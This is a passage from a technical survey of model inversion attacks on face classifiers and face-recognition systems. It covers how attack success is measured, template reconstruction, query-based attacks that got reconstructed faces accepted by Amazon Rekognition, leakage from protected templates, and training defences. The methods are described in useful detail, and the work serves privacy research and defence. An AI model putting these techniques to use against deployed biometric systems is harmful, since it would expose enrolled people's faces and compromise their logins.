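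*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) adds a cut-off. It deals with attacks on face templates, the lists of features that recognition systems store, but the same test would work for classifiers. An attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(\hat{x}) \rVert\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert} \ge \tau$$

The researchers set $\tau$ so that the recogniser wrongly accepts different people about as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. They average the results from two recognisers, neither of which is the model under attack. Unlike a classifier of 530 people, these recognisers can reject a face altogether.

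The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of image features, for real photographs ($r$) and generated ones ($g$). FID takes no account of who is in each picture. If an attack recovered all 530 faces perfectly and somebody then mixed up the names, FID would stay exactly the same while attack accuracy fell to nearly zero.

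A reconstruction of one particular photograph can be judged more directly, by comparing it with the original pixel by pixel or by structure. *SoK* warns that high structural similarity may come mostly from the background, while an imperfect face may still identify the person. It recommends reporting image similarity together with a test of whether the reconstruction identifies the person.

### An evaluator with the same blind spots

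The evaluator can also assign a reconstruction that overfits the target classifier to the wrong person if both networks have learned the same mistake. Suppose most photographs of one actor show heavy make-up under warm light. If both networks are trained on those photographs, they may associate orange skin with the actor. Optimising a face against the target classifier would then make it more orange, and the evaluator would identify it as the actor even if the nose, eyes and jaw were wrong.

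Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, compare such failures to Type I adversarial examples, which are images that keep a classifier's answer although a person would see something different. If $T$ is the target classifier, $h$ an ideal judge of identity and $x$ a real photograph of person $y$, a false positive is a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with

$$T(\hat{x}) = T(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad h(\hat{x}) \ne h(x)$$

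The two kinds of image fit the same definition, but that doesn't explain why a second classifier should accept them. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks that have learned the same task from similar data, as the target classifier and the evaluator have.

Training the evaluator on different photographs from those used to train the target classifier could remove some of their shared errors. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, in tests on everyday objects and military vehicles. For faces, researchers could divide each person's photographs between the two networks, but both would still learn to tell the same people apart and might rely on the same shortcuts.

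### Re-scoring published attacks with Gemini

Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluator with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that handles text and images. They showed it one reconstruction beside four private photographs of the target and asked whether the images showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no.

They first tried this on real photographs from FaceScrub. Gemini answered yes for 94 per cent of the pairings that showed the same person and 4 per cent of those that didn't. They then re-scored 27 attack set-ups, including four with defended classifiers. The table gives six of the 23 set-ups with undefended classifiers. The FaceScrub targets are ResNet-18 networks and the CelebA targets are VGG16 networks.

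| Attack | Public → private images | Accuracy by evaluator | Accuracy by Gemini | Evaluator's acceptance of faces Gemini accepted | Evaluator's acceptance of faces Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FFHQ → FaceScrub | 91% | 28% | 95% | 90% |
| IF-GMI | FFHQ → FaceScrub | 96% | 34% | 98% | 95% |
| IF-GMI | MetFaces → FaceScrub | 72.5% | 1.6% | 91% | 72% |
| KEDMI | CelebA → CelebA | 73% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
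| LOMMA | CelebA → CelebA | 90% | 80% | 90% | 91% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA → CelebA | 99% | 74% | 98% | 99% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, which ranged from 41 to 99 per cent on undefended classifiers. The 99 per cent for PLG-MI means that the evaluator accepted nearly every face, including those that Gemini rejected. It is not the share of successes that Gemini rejected, which was about 26 per cent for PLG-MI and 71 per cent for PPA.

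Some of the apparent progress between attacks disappears when Gemini judges the faces instead of the evaluator. PLG-MI's lead over KEDMI falls from 26 percentage points to four, and LOMMA scores higher than both. The ranking of targets by how easy they are to attack can also change. With the evaluator, PPA scored 12 points higher against a ResNet-18 than against a MaxViT, a newer type of network. With Gemini, it scored two points higher against the MaxViT.

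In the PPA test, the evaluator accepted Gemini's matches and non-matches at almost the same rate, so at least one of the two was unreliable on these faces. It could be Gemini, since near-random answers from it would produce the same pattern.

Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The published percentages imply that people accepted 62 of these faces and rejected 153. Gemini accepted 95 per cent of the faces that people accepted and 23 per cent of those they rejected. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the false-positive rate was 15 per cent for Gemini and 44 per cent for the standard evaluator.

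Gemini agrees with people better than the evaluator does, but its answers aren't ground truth. If it also wrongly accepted 23 per cent of non-matches in the PPA test, most of the 28 per cent it accepted there would be mistakes, and the real figure would be about 8 per cent. But its error rate must vary a lot, since it accepted only 1.6 per cent of the faces made with the artwork generator. The evaluator's 44 per cent is well below many of the rates based on Gemini's answers. The mix of attacks was different, and dropping the 85 disputed images probably removed the hardest cases.

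The artwork result is the strangest, because in Qiu and colleagues' tests of the same kind of attack, the average FaceNet distance was 0.838, much closer to the distance for Torp and colleagues' ordinary classifier than for their shuffled one. The prompt didn't tell Gemini to ignore a painted look, so that may be partly why it rejected the faces.

To test whether adversarial patterns caused the false positives, Ho and colleagues compared the rejected reconstructions with random photographs of strangers from FFHQ, each labelled with the name of a random person in FaceScrub. The standard evaluator matched 89 per cent of the rejected PPA faces to the target, but under 1 per cent of the strangers to their assigned names. A MaxViT evaluator still accepted 74 per cent of the rejected faces, so changing the evaluator's design helped only a little.

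This is good evidence that the evaluator accepts faces that Gemini doesn't, but weaker evidence that adversarial patterns are the reason. A random stranger will often differ from the target in gender, age and hair colour. A reconstruction may match the target in all three and still not look like the same person. An evaluator that must assign every face to one of 530 people could well label that reconstruction as the target. A fairer control would use photographs of strangers whom the target classifier already misclassifies as the target.

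### The same faces, two evaluators

Smith and colleagues kept the reconstructions fixed and changed how they trained the evaluator. They trained one Inception-v3 normally and another adversarially. In adversarial training, each training photograph is altered slightly to cause a mistake, here by up to 3.1 per cent of each pixel's range, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. It then has to rely less on faint patterns and more on features that a person can see.

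They scored faces that standard PPA had recovered from ResNet-152 classifiers, some of which had also had adversarial training:

| Target classifier | FaceScrub, standard evaluator | FaceScrub, adversarially trained evaluator | CelebA, standard evaluator | CelebA, adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
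| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On FaceScrub, the undefended classifier appears to leak the most of the three under the standard evaluator and the least under the other. The classifier with stronger adversarial training appears to leak about half as much as the undefended one under the standard evaluator, but about twice as much under the other. On CelebA, switching evaluators reverses the ranking of all three classifiers.

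Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluator understates leakage when the target classifier relies on visible features. They may be right, because an evaluator that depends on faint patterns can miss a visible likeness. But their conclusion depends on the adversarially trained evaluator being more accurate on those faces, and they acknowledge that neither evaluator is ground truth.

The adversarially trained evaluator can also make the same mistakes as a target. On FaceScrub, the evaluator and the classifier with stronger adversarial training both learned from images altered by up to the same maximum amount, so they may use similar features for reasons unrelated to what people notice. The evaluator is also less accurate on real photographs, at 93.3 per cent on FaceScrub and 83.4 per cent on CelebA.

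FaceNet, which shares no classes with either evaluator, doesn't settle the question. For the FaceScrub targets, the FaceNet distance was 0.806 for the undefended classifier, 0.758 with weaker adversarial training and 0.849 with stronger. By this measure, the classifier with stronger adversarial training leaks slightly less than the undefended one, not twice as much. The 47-point gap between the evaluators shows how much the score depends on the choice of evaluator, but not how many faces a person would recognise.

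### What researchers have asked people

Workers in the 2015 Mechanical Turk study had to find the target among five photographs or say that the person wasn't there. In most later studies, participants have the easier task of choosing which of two reconstructions looks more like the target.

Nguyen and colleagues used this design to compare LOKT with BREP-MI. For each of 50 target people, ten workers saw five real photographs and one reconstruction from each attack. They chose LOKT's face 64 per cent of the time. In *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024), 20 people judged 50 targets in the same way and preferred the paper's own attack to RLB-MI 74 per cent of the time. In two papers on defences, people compared faces reconstructed from two defended classifiers and chose the better likeness. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024) had ten people judge each of 300 targets, and *Random Erasing vs.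 Model Inversion* (2024) collected 450 votes in its low-resolution test, three for each pair.

None of these questions can show that an attack worked, because people asked to choose between two faces must pick one even if both are poor likenesses. Sharper pictures also have an advantage. When Li and colleagues tested Diff-MI, they asked about realism and likeness separately, and noticed that workers tended to favour the more realistic image even when judging likeness. The most realistic face is not always the best likeness. In *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023), people ranked the faces from a StyleGAN search as the most realistic on average, but not as the best at preserving identity.

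*MIBench* (2024) compared 12 attacks at once. Its 160 participants saw five private photographs of each of 60 people and picked the three most similar reconstructions. They selected PPA's faces 56 per cent of the time, IF-GMI's 42 per cent and KEDMI's 8 per cent. IF-GMI had scored slightly higher than PPA with Qiu and colleagues' evaluator on a similar task, so human and evaluator rankings of the best attacks can differ. But participants had to choose three faces even if none looked like the target.

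Identification is a better test, and people have done fairly well at it. Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, attacked a face classifier using only its confidence scores. Participants identified 60 per cent of the recovered faces on average, and 53 per cent of participants felt confident or very confident in their answers. Dionysiou and colleagues also note that there is no agreed standard for an effective inversion attack.

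In the tests of MIRROR, how often people identified the target depended on which other faces they had to choose from. In each of 20 questions, nine people saw a reconstruction and had to pick the target from five photographs, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They were right 96 per cent of the time when the other four photographs showed random people. Accuracy fell to 89 per cent when the others were people whom the target classifier tended to confuse with the target, and to 79 per cent when they were strangers whom it had mistaken for the target.

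These figures are consistent with Gemini's low scores for other attacks. A reconstruction with the right gender, age and hair may be the obvious choice among five photographs, even if few people would say it shows the same person.

### What a sound test would include

The decoys, which are photographs of other people, should resemble the target in general traits. MIRROR's hardest test uses people the classifier mistakes for the target, which is a good method because they share the features the search was meant to produce. Each question also needs a "none of these" answer, and the target should be missing from some questions.

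Suppose participants pick the target 70 per cent of the time when the target is among the candidates. The reconstruction is a good likeness if they pick somebody only 10 per cent of the time when the target is absent, but if they pick somebody 80 per cent of the time, they are probably just choosing the closest face. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately. *DiffMI* (2025), an attack on face recognisers that is unrelated to Diff-MI, came close to this design by asking ten people both whether two images showed the same person and which candidate matched a reconstruction. Several complained that two of the male candidates looked too similar, although good decoys should look similar.

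The test also needs a comparison with faces that the attack did not generate. For MIRROR, 120 people chose between its reconstructions and public photographs of strangers, which were the photographs the classifier scored highest for the same targets. About 31 per cent of the answers favoured the stranger's photograph. Without such a comparison, readers cannot tell how much of a likeness the attack created and how much the attacker could have found in a public collection.

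Unfamiliar faces are hard to judge, so participants should see several photographs of each person. *PFStorer* (2024), a study of restoring damaged photographs, showed four and included five control questions with obvious answers to catch inattentive participants. The reconstructions should be a random sample of the attack's output, not the best examples. They should also cover many targets, because collecting more answers about one face doesn't show how well the attack works on others.

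## The kinds of image classifier that have been attacked

Most published attacks use two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA, and a few standard networks. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes deep networks such as the 152-layer ResNet-152 practical to train. DenseNets pass each layer's output to all the later layers in the same block. MaxViT combines convolution with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate distant parts of an image.

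| Target classifier and dataset | Classes | Images per class | Image size | Access | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, AT&T faces | 40 | 10 | 92×112, grey | Weights | 75%, judged by people |
| Small convolutional network, FaceScrub | 530 | About 90 | 64×64, grey | Scores | Judged by eye only |
| VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, CelebA | 1,000 | About 30 | 64×64 | Weights | 97–100% |
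| ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, CelebA | 1,000 | About 30 | 64×64 | Labels | 92–94% |
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 530 | About 90 | 224×224 | Weights | 98% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | 530 | About 90 | 224×224 | Weights | 95% |
| MaxViT, FaceScrub | 530 | About 90 | 224×224 | Weights | About 79% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 1,000 | About 30 | 224×224 | Weights | 91% |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | 1,000 | About 30 | 224×224 | Weights | 73% |
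| ResNet-152, Stanford Dogs | 120 | About 170 | 224×224 | Weights | 95% |
| Digit classifier, handwritten digits | 5 | About 6,000 | 28×28, grey | Weights | 80% |

The FaceScrub counts come from Yang and colleagues' copy, and other copies differ because some of the original photographs are no longer online. The MaxViT figure follows from Ho and colleagues' finding that Plug & Play scored 12 points lower on MaxViT than on a ResNet-18.

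Small differences in the last column mean little, since three papers got different results when they ran Plug & Play on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. Struppek and colleagues got 93 per cent, Torp and colleagues 88 and Smith and colleagues 82, even though the last two papers have the same three authors. The gap between datasets is larger. With their adapted attack, Smith and colleagues reached 97 per cent on FaceScrub but only 70 on CelebA, which has nearly twice as many people and about a third as many photographs of each.

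Some of the attacked classifiers are ready-made networks that anyone can download. An and colleagues used MIRROR to attack networks of this kind that each recognise between 2,622 and 10,575 people, far more than any classifier in the table.

Attackers have also targeted models that reply in text. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) attacks LLaVA-1.6-7B, which takes an image and a question. Its reply is a sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, so the search has to raise the score of several tokens at once. The best version of the attack adjusts the weight of each token at every step. It reached 61 per cent on FaceScrub, 67 on CelebA and 78 on Stanford Dogs. A multimodal model scored the FaceScrub faces, and such models can be much stricter than a standard evaluator, as Gemini was, so the FaceScrub figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

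### Why most of the targets are faces

In a face classifier, each class is one person, so a good class-representative image reveals what that person looks like. Photographs of the same person differ in lighting and expression, but they share features such as the spacing of the eyes and the shape of the nose, which a single image can show. Trucks vary too much for one image to represent them all in the same way.

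Faces are also convenient for researchers. An attacker can use a StyleGAN trained on 70,000 public portraits, and an evaluator can measure likeness with a ready-made recogniser such as FaceNet. Software can line up the eyes in every photograph, so the generator doesn't have to learn where the face is in the picture. Other kinds of image may be harder to recover just because they lack this alignment.

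Some face classifiers predict something other than identity. Zhao and colleagues' classifier predicts emotion, so the most faithful picture of its "happy" class would not show any particular person.

### Dogs, digits and X-rays

Struppek and colleagues attacked three dog-breed classifiers using a StyleGAN trained on close-up portraits of dogs. The classifiers' private training photographs showed whole scenes with dogs in them. Despite this difference, attack accuracy was between 92 and 95 per cent, about as high as on FaceScrub.

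The dog-breed test was easier than the face tests in one respect, because the public and private collections shared some breeds. The generator could already produce images of beagles before the attack began, whereas a face attacker's public images are supposed to exclude the target. An accurate image of a beagle also doesn't identify any dog in the training set, and Struppek and colleagues say this setting probably carries no privacy risk.

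GMI could recover handwritten digits that its generator had never seen, but the class "7" contains thousands of examples, so a recovered 7 doesn't reveal how any one person writes. The classes of everyday objects that Yin and colleagues recovered also contain many examples, so a recovered image doesn't show any particular object.

When a chest X-ray classifier's classes are diagnoses, a successful attack produces a chest with typical signs of the disease rather than a particular patient's X-ray. Zhang and colleagues' pixel search failed to produce even this, and did no better than guessing. The privacy risk would be greater if all the images in a class came from one patient, just as each class in a face recogniser is one person.

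Images that don't show people can also be secret. Shumaker and colleagues included military vehicles in their tests, and an attacker might want only a typical picture of an unannounced vehicle.

### Deployed recognisers usually have no classes

A company that used a classifier of 530 people to control its doors would have to add a class whenever it hired somebody. Most face-recognition systems avoid this by comparing faces. As Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*, developers commonly train the network as a classifier and then stop using its last layer. The rest of the network, the backbone, turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. When somebody enrols, the system stores their embedding as a template. Later it accepts a new photograph $a$ if

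$$\phi(a)\cdot t \ge \tau$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the new embedding, $t$ is the template, and both have length 1. The left side is their cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The people enrolled in the system needn't have been in the network's training data, and the backbone has no class for any of them, so an attacker who wants an enrolled person's face needs that person's template or some way to compare images with it.

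Huang and colleagues tried to recover training faces from a backbone alone. Their attack first learns to tell training photographs from others, using the feature means stored in the network's batch normalisation layers. For a layer with $b$ features, it computes

$$d = \frac{1}{b}\lVert \bar{v} - u \rVert_2^2$$

where $\bar{v}$ contains the photograph's average features and $u$ the stored means. A very small network then guesses from these distances whether the photograph was in the training set. It was right 87 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The second stage searches StyleGAN's codes for faces that this network takes for training photographs.

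The second stage worked poorly. The search raised attack accuracy only from 7 to 10 per cent and reduced the average distance to the nearest training photograph only from 1.51 to 1.48. Plug & Play with the classification layer achieved 25 per cent accuracy and a distance of 0.62. The attacker also needs the backbone's weights and can't choose whom to reconstruct.

### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

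A stolen template is far more useful. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates*, train a small network to turn a template of 512 numbers into a code for StyleGAN, which then draws the face. It is an inverse network with a ready-made generator attached. Its main loss compares the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ with the original photograph $a$ twice:

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \phi(a) - \phi(\hat{a}) \rVert_2^2$$

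The first term compares pixels and the second compares embeddings. A third network, trained as a critic, keeps the codes close to those StyleGAN normally uses.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel counted an attack as successful if the recognition system accepted the reconstruction, at a threshold where it wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000. They tested people from two datasets, MOBIO and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), whose photographs they hadn't used to train the attack. In every row of this table, the stolen template came from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser:

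| System that received the reconstruction | ArcFace's weights | MOBIO | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Known | 92% | 87% |
| ArcFace | Unknown | 82% | 77% |
| Swin, a transformer | Known | 74% | 59% |
| HRNet, a convolutional network | Known | 71% | 37% |

The last two rows are better evidence of a likeness, because the attack never trained against those systems. They also understate it somewhat, since HRNet accepted only 78 per cent of genuine pairs of LFW photographs at the same threshold.

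Training with pixel error alone gave a success rate of zero on MOBIO, while training with the embedding term alone gave 82 per cent. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why early inverse networks lost people's identities. From a few failures, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel conclude that the method does worse on elderly and dark-skinned people, which they attribute to biases in the training data.

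### Templates with cryptographic protection

Services store passwords as hashes rather than plain text. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of the same person give slightly different embeddings and therefore completely different hashes. A fuzzy extractor stores helper data that corrects these small differences before hashing.

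Suppose a template is the single number 43, and the system rounds to multiples of 10. The nearest multiple is 40, so the system stores a helper of −3 and the hash of 43. At the next login the camera gives 41. Adding the helper gives 38, which rounds to 40, and subtracting the helper gives 43 again, so the hash matches.

But the helper reveals part of the template. A thief who reads −3 knows that the template ends in 3. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) shows that existing schemes leak in much this way. These schemes round the template to a point on a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. In one of them, most coordinates of the nearest lattice point are zero, so much of the helper is the template with its signs reversed.

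Their attack, PIPE, trains a diffusion model to draw faces from the helper data. Prabhakar and colleagues trained it on 9,177 people from CelebA and tested it on 1,000 other people from each of three datasets. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its FaceNet embedding was close enough to the original's to pass as the same person. PIPE succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time against unprotected embeddings and against the weakest scheme, and 61 to 67 per cent of the time against two stronger versions. A random stranger's photograph would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

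Prabhakar and colleagues also propose their own scheme, Snapper-FE, which hashes the rounded values and stores no offset. PIPE's success rate against it was between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent, no better than guessing. On CelebA, however, the share of genuine users accepted fell from 91 to 84 per cent, and the share of strangers accepted rose from 0.6 to 4 per cent. Taking a majority vote over several photographs at login recovered most of the loss. The security proof assumes the rounded templates are unpredictable enough, but Prabhakar and colleagues haven't measured this for real faces.

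### Climbing a similarity score

An attacker without a template may still be able to submit images and read how similar each one is to an enrolled person. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, search with these scores alone. Their attack, DarkerBB, builds each candidate from an average face $\mu$ and 1,024 eigenfaces, which are the main patterns of variation among public portraits:

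$$x = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{1024} c_i e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is an eigenface and $c_i$ is how much of it to add. At each step the attack picks a random direction $u$, submits two faces on opposite sides of the current one, and moves towards the better match:

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\,k\,\frac{S(c+u) - S(c-u)}{2\sigma}\,u$$

$S$ is the similarity score, $k$ is 1,024, $\sigma$ sets the typical size of $u$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step takes two queries, instead of two for every pixel as in the 2015 method. Ten short trial runs and one long run take 20,000 steps in total, or 40,000 queries per face. (Elsewhere the paper gives 20,000 queries, apparently counting each step once.)

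Razzhigaev and colleagues tested the reconstructions by substituting them for one photograph in each matching pair of a standard face-matching test. On LFW, ArcFace, the system under attack, was right 99.8 per cent of the time, the same as with real photographs. FaceNet, which the attack hadn't used, was right 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 99.2 per cent for real photographs. These figures overstate the attack's success, because half of the pairs show different people and contain no reconstruction. If FaceNet judged all of those pairs correctly, it recognised about 84 per cent of the reconstructed faces.

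The search can also overfit. ArcFace's similarity score kept rising for 45,000 steps, but FaceNet's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and then tended to fall.

An attacker can use far fewer queries by treating each similarity score as an equation. If a template is (0.6, 0.8), for example, faces with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) get scores of 0.6 and 0.8, which are the template's two numbers. Real templates are much longer, so 100 queries can't determine every number. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, choose their 100 faces to cover the directions in which embeddings vary most. They work out an approximate template for a public recogniser and turn it into a picture with an inverse network.

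Kim and colleagues tested a 100-query attack on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The service accepted 92.8 per cent of the reconstructions of people from LFW. When they re-ran the 100-query attack from *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the service accepted 0.33 per cent at the same threshold.

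Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the accepted faces don't look like the targets, even though some of the reconstructions scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person. The attack is therefore a serious threat to a login system, but the attacker may learn little about what the person looks like.

*Reconstructing protected biometric templates* (2025) describes an attack that recovers templates even when the score is hidden, by observing only whether each login succeeds. Its reconstructed faces pass more than 98 per cent of the time. The attack works whatever protection the stored template has, if the attacker can submit enough faces. A service using Snapper-FE, which protects against a stolen database, would therefore still need to limit login attempts.

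### How close the laboratory comes to systems in use

The classifiers in the table differ from most deployed systems in almost every respect that matters to an attacker. They must assign any image to one of a fixed list of people, and the attacker usually has their weights. A deployed system can reject a stranger, and its operator often keeps the weights private and may limit queries. High attack accuracy on CelebA is evidence that a network's weights can hold recoverable information about its training faces, but it is weak evidence that someone could extract an employee's face from a door-entry system.

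Template and similarity attacks are closer to real-world use, and the Rekognition test used a real product. Results on such products depend heavily on the task. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022), Rekognition and Microsoft Azure matched fewer than 5 per cent of reconstructed faces to the right person. The services had to pick each person out of 5,000 enrolled people, whereas Kim and colleagues' attack had to match only one enrolled face and could use Rekognition's own scores.

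Even Kim and colleagues enrolled the benchmark photographs themselves and submitted their reconstructions as image files. They didn't attack anyone's deployed system or test whether a printed face could fool a camera that checks for fakes. Such checks may not always work, since Prabhakar and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2026 that printed photographs unlocked many commercial smartphones.

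None of these papers documents a criminal or other outside attacker inverting a system in use. In May 2025, Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* described template inversion as "mostly theoretical, at least so far". But such an attack could be hard to notice, because a thief with a copy of the template database can rebuild the faces on a private machine, without sending the service thousands of similar queries that would leave a record on its computers.

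## What makes a classifier easier or harder to invert

Some classifiers are easier to invert than others, even when the attacker has the same access. When Zhang and colleagues introduced GMI, they argued that, in general, the better a classifier recognises people, the more it must leak about them. They supported this with a theorem, which holds under its assumptions but leaves out much of what later experiments found.

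### The theorem about predictive power

The theorem concerns a classifier's predictive power, which is how much its confidence in the right answer depends on seeing the sensitive part of the image. If the attacker has no part of the image to begin with, the definition for person $k$ reduces to

$$U_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid k)}\big[\log f_k(x)\big] - \log \bar{f}_k$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the confidence score for person $k$ on image $x$, and $\bar{f}_k$ is the average of that score over faces in general. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph of the target a score of 0.9 and faces in general an average of 0.002. Its predictive power for the target is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.002, or 6.1. A weaker classifier that gives the target's photographs 0.5, with the same average for faces in general, has a power of 5.5.

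The best an attacker can do, on this account, is to combine the classifier's scores with a good model of faces, $p(x)$, by Bayes' rule. This gives a distribution $p_f(x \mid k)$ over possible faces. The theorem states that if one classifier has at least as much predictive power as another for every class, its distribution is at least as close to the true one. Writing out the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows why:

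$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid k)\,\big\Vert\,p_f(x \mid k)\big) = A_k - U_k$$

The term $A_k$ doesn't depend on the classifier, so every unit of predictive power brings the attacker's distribution one unit closer.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows $p(x)$ well, perhaps from public photographs, and recovers a whole distribution instead of a few images. It doesn't cover whether a search can find good faces. Even the ideal distribution may be a poor guide to one person's appearance. The scores for 530 people add up to one, so $\bar{f}_k$ averages 1/530. For a typical person, the classifier can therefore make any face at most 530 times as likely as it was before, which leaves many strangers' faces in the distribution.

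Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training photographs per class and the use of dropout and batch normalisation, and found that attack accuracy generally rose with the classifier's predictive power. They also discuss an earlier analysis that linked leakage to overfitting, which seems to contradict this result. In that analysis, the attacker already has full knowledge of how images and labels are related, and leakage is what more the attacker can learn about one particular training set.

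Later experiments support a link between accuracy and leakage but show that other factors matter too. Torp and colleagues stopped training a FaceScrub ResNet-152 early, which lowered its test accuracy from 95.8 to 91.7 per cent and attack accuracy from 88 to 63 per cent. Another ResNet-152, defended with TL-DMI, had almost the same test accuracy, 91.1 per cent, but an attack accuracy of only 16 per cent. Gradient alignment also seems to affect leakage separately from accuracy. It slightly raised leakage while test accuracy fell, and Peng and colleagues found that it stays about the same across classifiers of different accuracy.

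### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input $z_i$ to its output, so that $z_{i+1} = z_i + g_i(z_i)$. When the attacker works backwards from the loss, the gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i+1}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_i}$$

A skip connection lets part of the gradient pass through a block unchanged. In *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024) suspected that this helps an attacker for the same reason it helps training. They removed the skip connections from one stage of a network at a time, trained each version on FaceScrub and attacked it with PPA. They left out the third of the four stages because removing its connections ruined the classifier.

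| Network | Nothing removed | Stage 1 removed | Stage 2 removed | Last stage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 91% | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 73% | 79% | 68% |
| ResNet-152 | 87% | 80% | 69% | 68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88% | 62% | 55% | 24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 75% | 55% | 59% | 21% |

Koh and colleagues conclude that skip connections in the last stage affect attack accuracy most. Their DenseNet results clearly support this, but the second stage mattered more for ResNet-34, and the two stages mattered about equally for ResNet-152. Some of the drop in attack accuracy also comes from the classifiers getting worse, since DenseNet-121's test accuracy fell from 95 to 87 per cent without its last-stage connections. When versions with the same test accuracy were compared, removing those connections lowered attack accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points for ResNets and 30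 to 35 for DenseNets.

Removing the last-stage skip connections from ResNet-101 caused more of the recovered faces to show the wrong person. Weaker gradients are probably not the whole explanation, because searches reached confidence scores close to 1 with or without those connections.

A test with RepVGG supports the same conclusion. RepVGG networks train with skip connections, and their developer can then merge each block into a single convolution that computes the same function. The merged networks had no skip connections but leaked about as much. Attack accuracy was 85 per cent before merging and 86 after for one version, and 81 both before and after for another. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. Skip connections therefore seem to matter because of what a network learns while training with them, not because they are present during the attack.

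As a defence, Koh and colleagues propose either removing the last-stage connections, which they call RoLSS, or shrinking them. Shrinking reduces the classifier's accuracy less than removal does, but it also protects less. On DenseNet-201, shrinking lowered test accuracy by about one point and attack accuracy by 12 points.

### Freezing the early layers

Developers often train a classifier on a large public dataset, then adjust it to the private one, normally changing every layer. *Model Inversion Robustness* proposes a defence called TL-DMI, which freezes the early layers after the public stage so that the private photographs change only the later ones.

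The reasoning is that early layers detect edges and patches of colour, which are much the same in any collection of photographs. The paper checked which layers matter using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a loss is to each weight. The early layers mattered most for reconstruction quality, and the later ones for classification.

On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the defence froze 2.8 million of the 11.7 million weights. The classifier's test accuracy was about 91 per cent, and PPA's attack accuracy was 22 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when all the weights could change. Freezing also reduced attack accuracy on a MaxViT from 80 to 21 per cent. On a classifier of dog breeds, attack accuracy fell from 92 to 61 per cent while test accuracy rose from 75 to 80 per cent, so a more accurate classifier doesn't always leak more.

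*Model Inversion Robustness* explains this by the number of weights that store private information. But in one test on a ResNet-34, the defence froze less than 2 per cent of the weights, and attack accuracy still fell from 39 to 24 per cent. Test accuracy also fell by seven points, which must account for some of the drop in attack accuracy, but the position of the frozen weights probably still matters more than their number.

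### Dependence, overconfidence and decoys

Every defence has two aims, which Zhou and colleagues define as making reconstructions worse and keeping the classifier accurate. The earliest training defences tried to do this by limiting how much of the image survives inside the network. MID adds a penalty for mutual information, which measures how much the classifier's output reveals about its input. BiDO applies a similar penalty to the features $Z$ in the network's inner layers, and adds a reward to protect accuracy:

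$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_x\, d(X, Z) - \lambda_y\, d(Z, Y)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ is the person's label and $d$ measures dependence. Training penalises features that depend on the image and rewards features that depend on the label.

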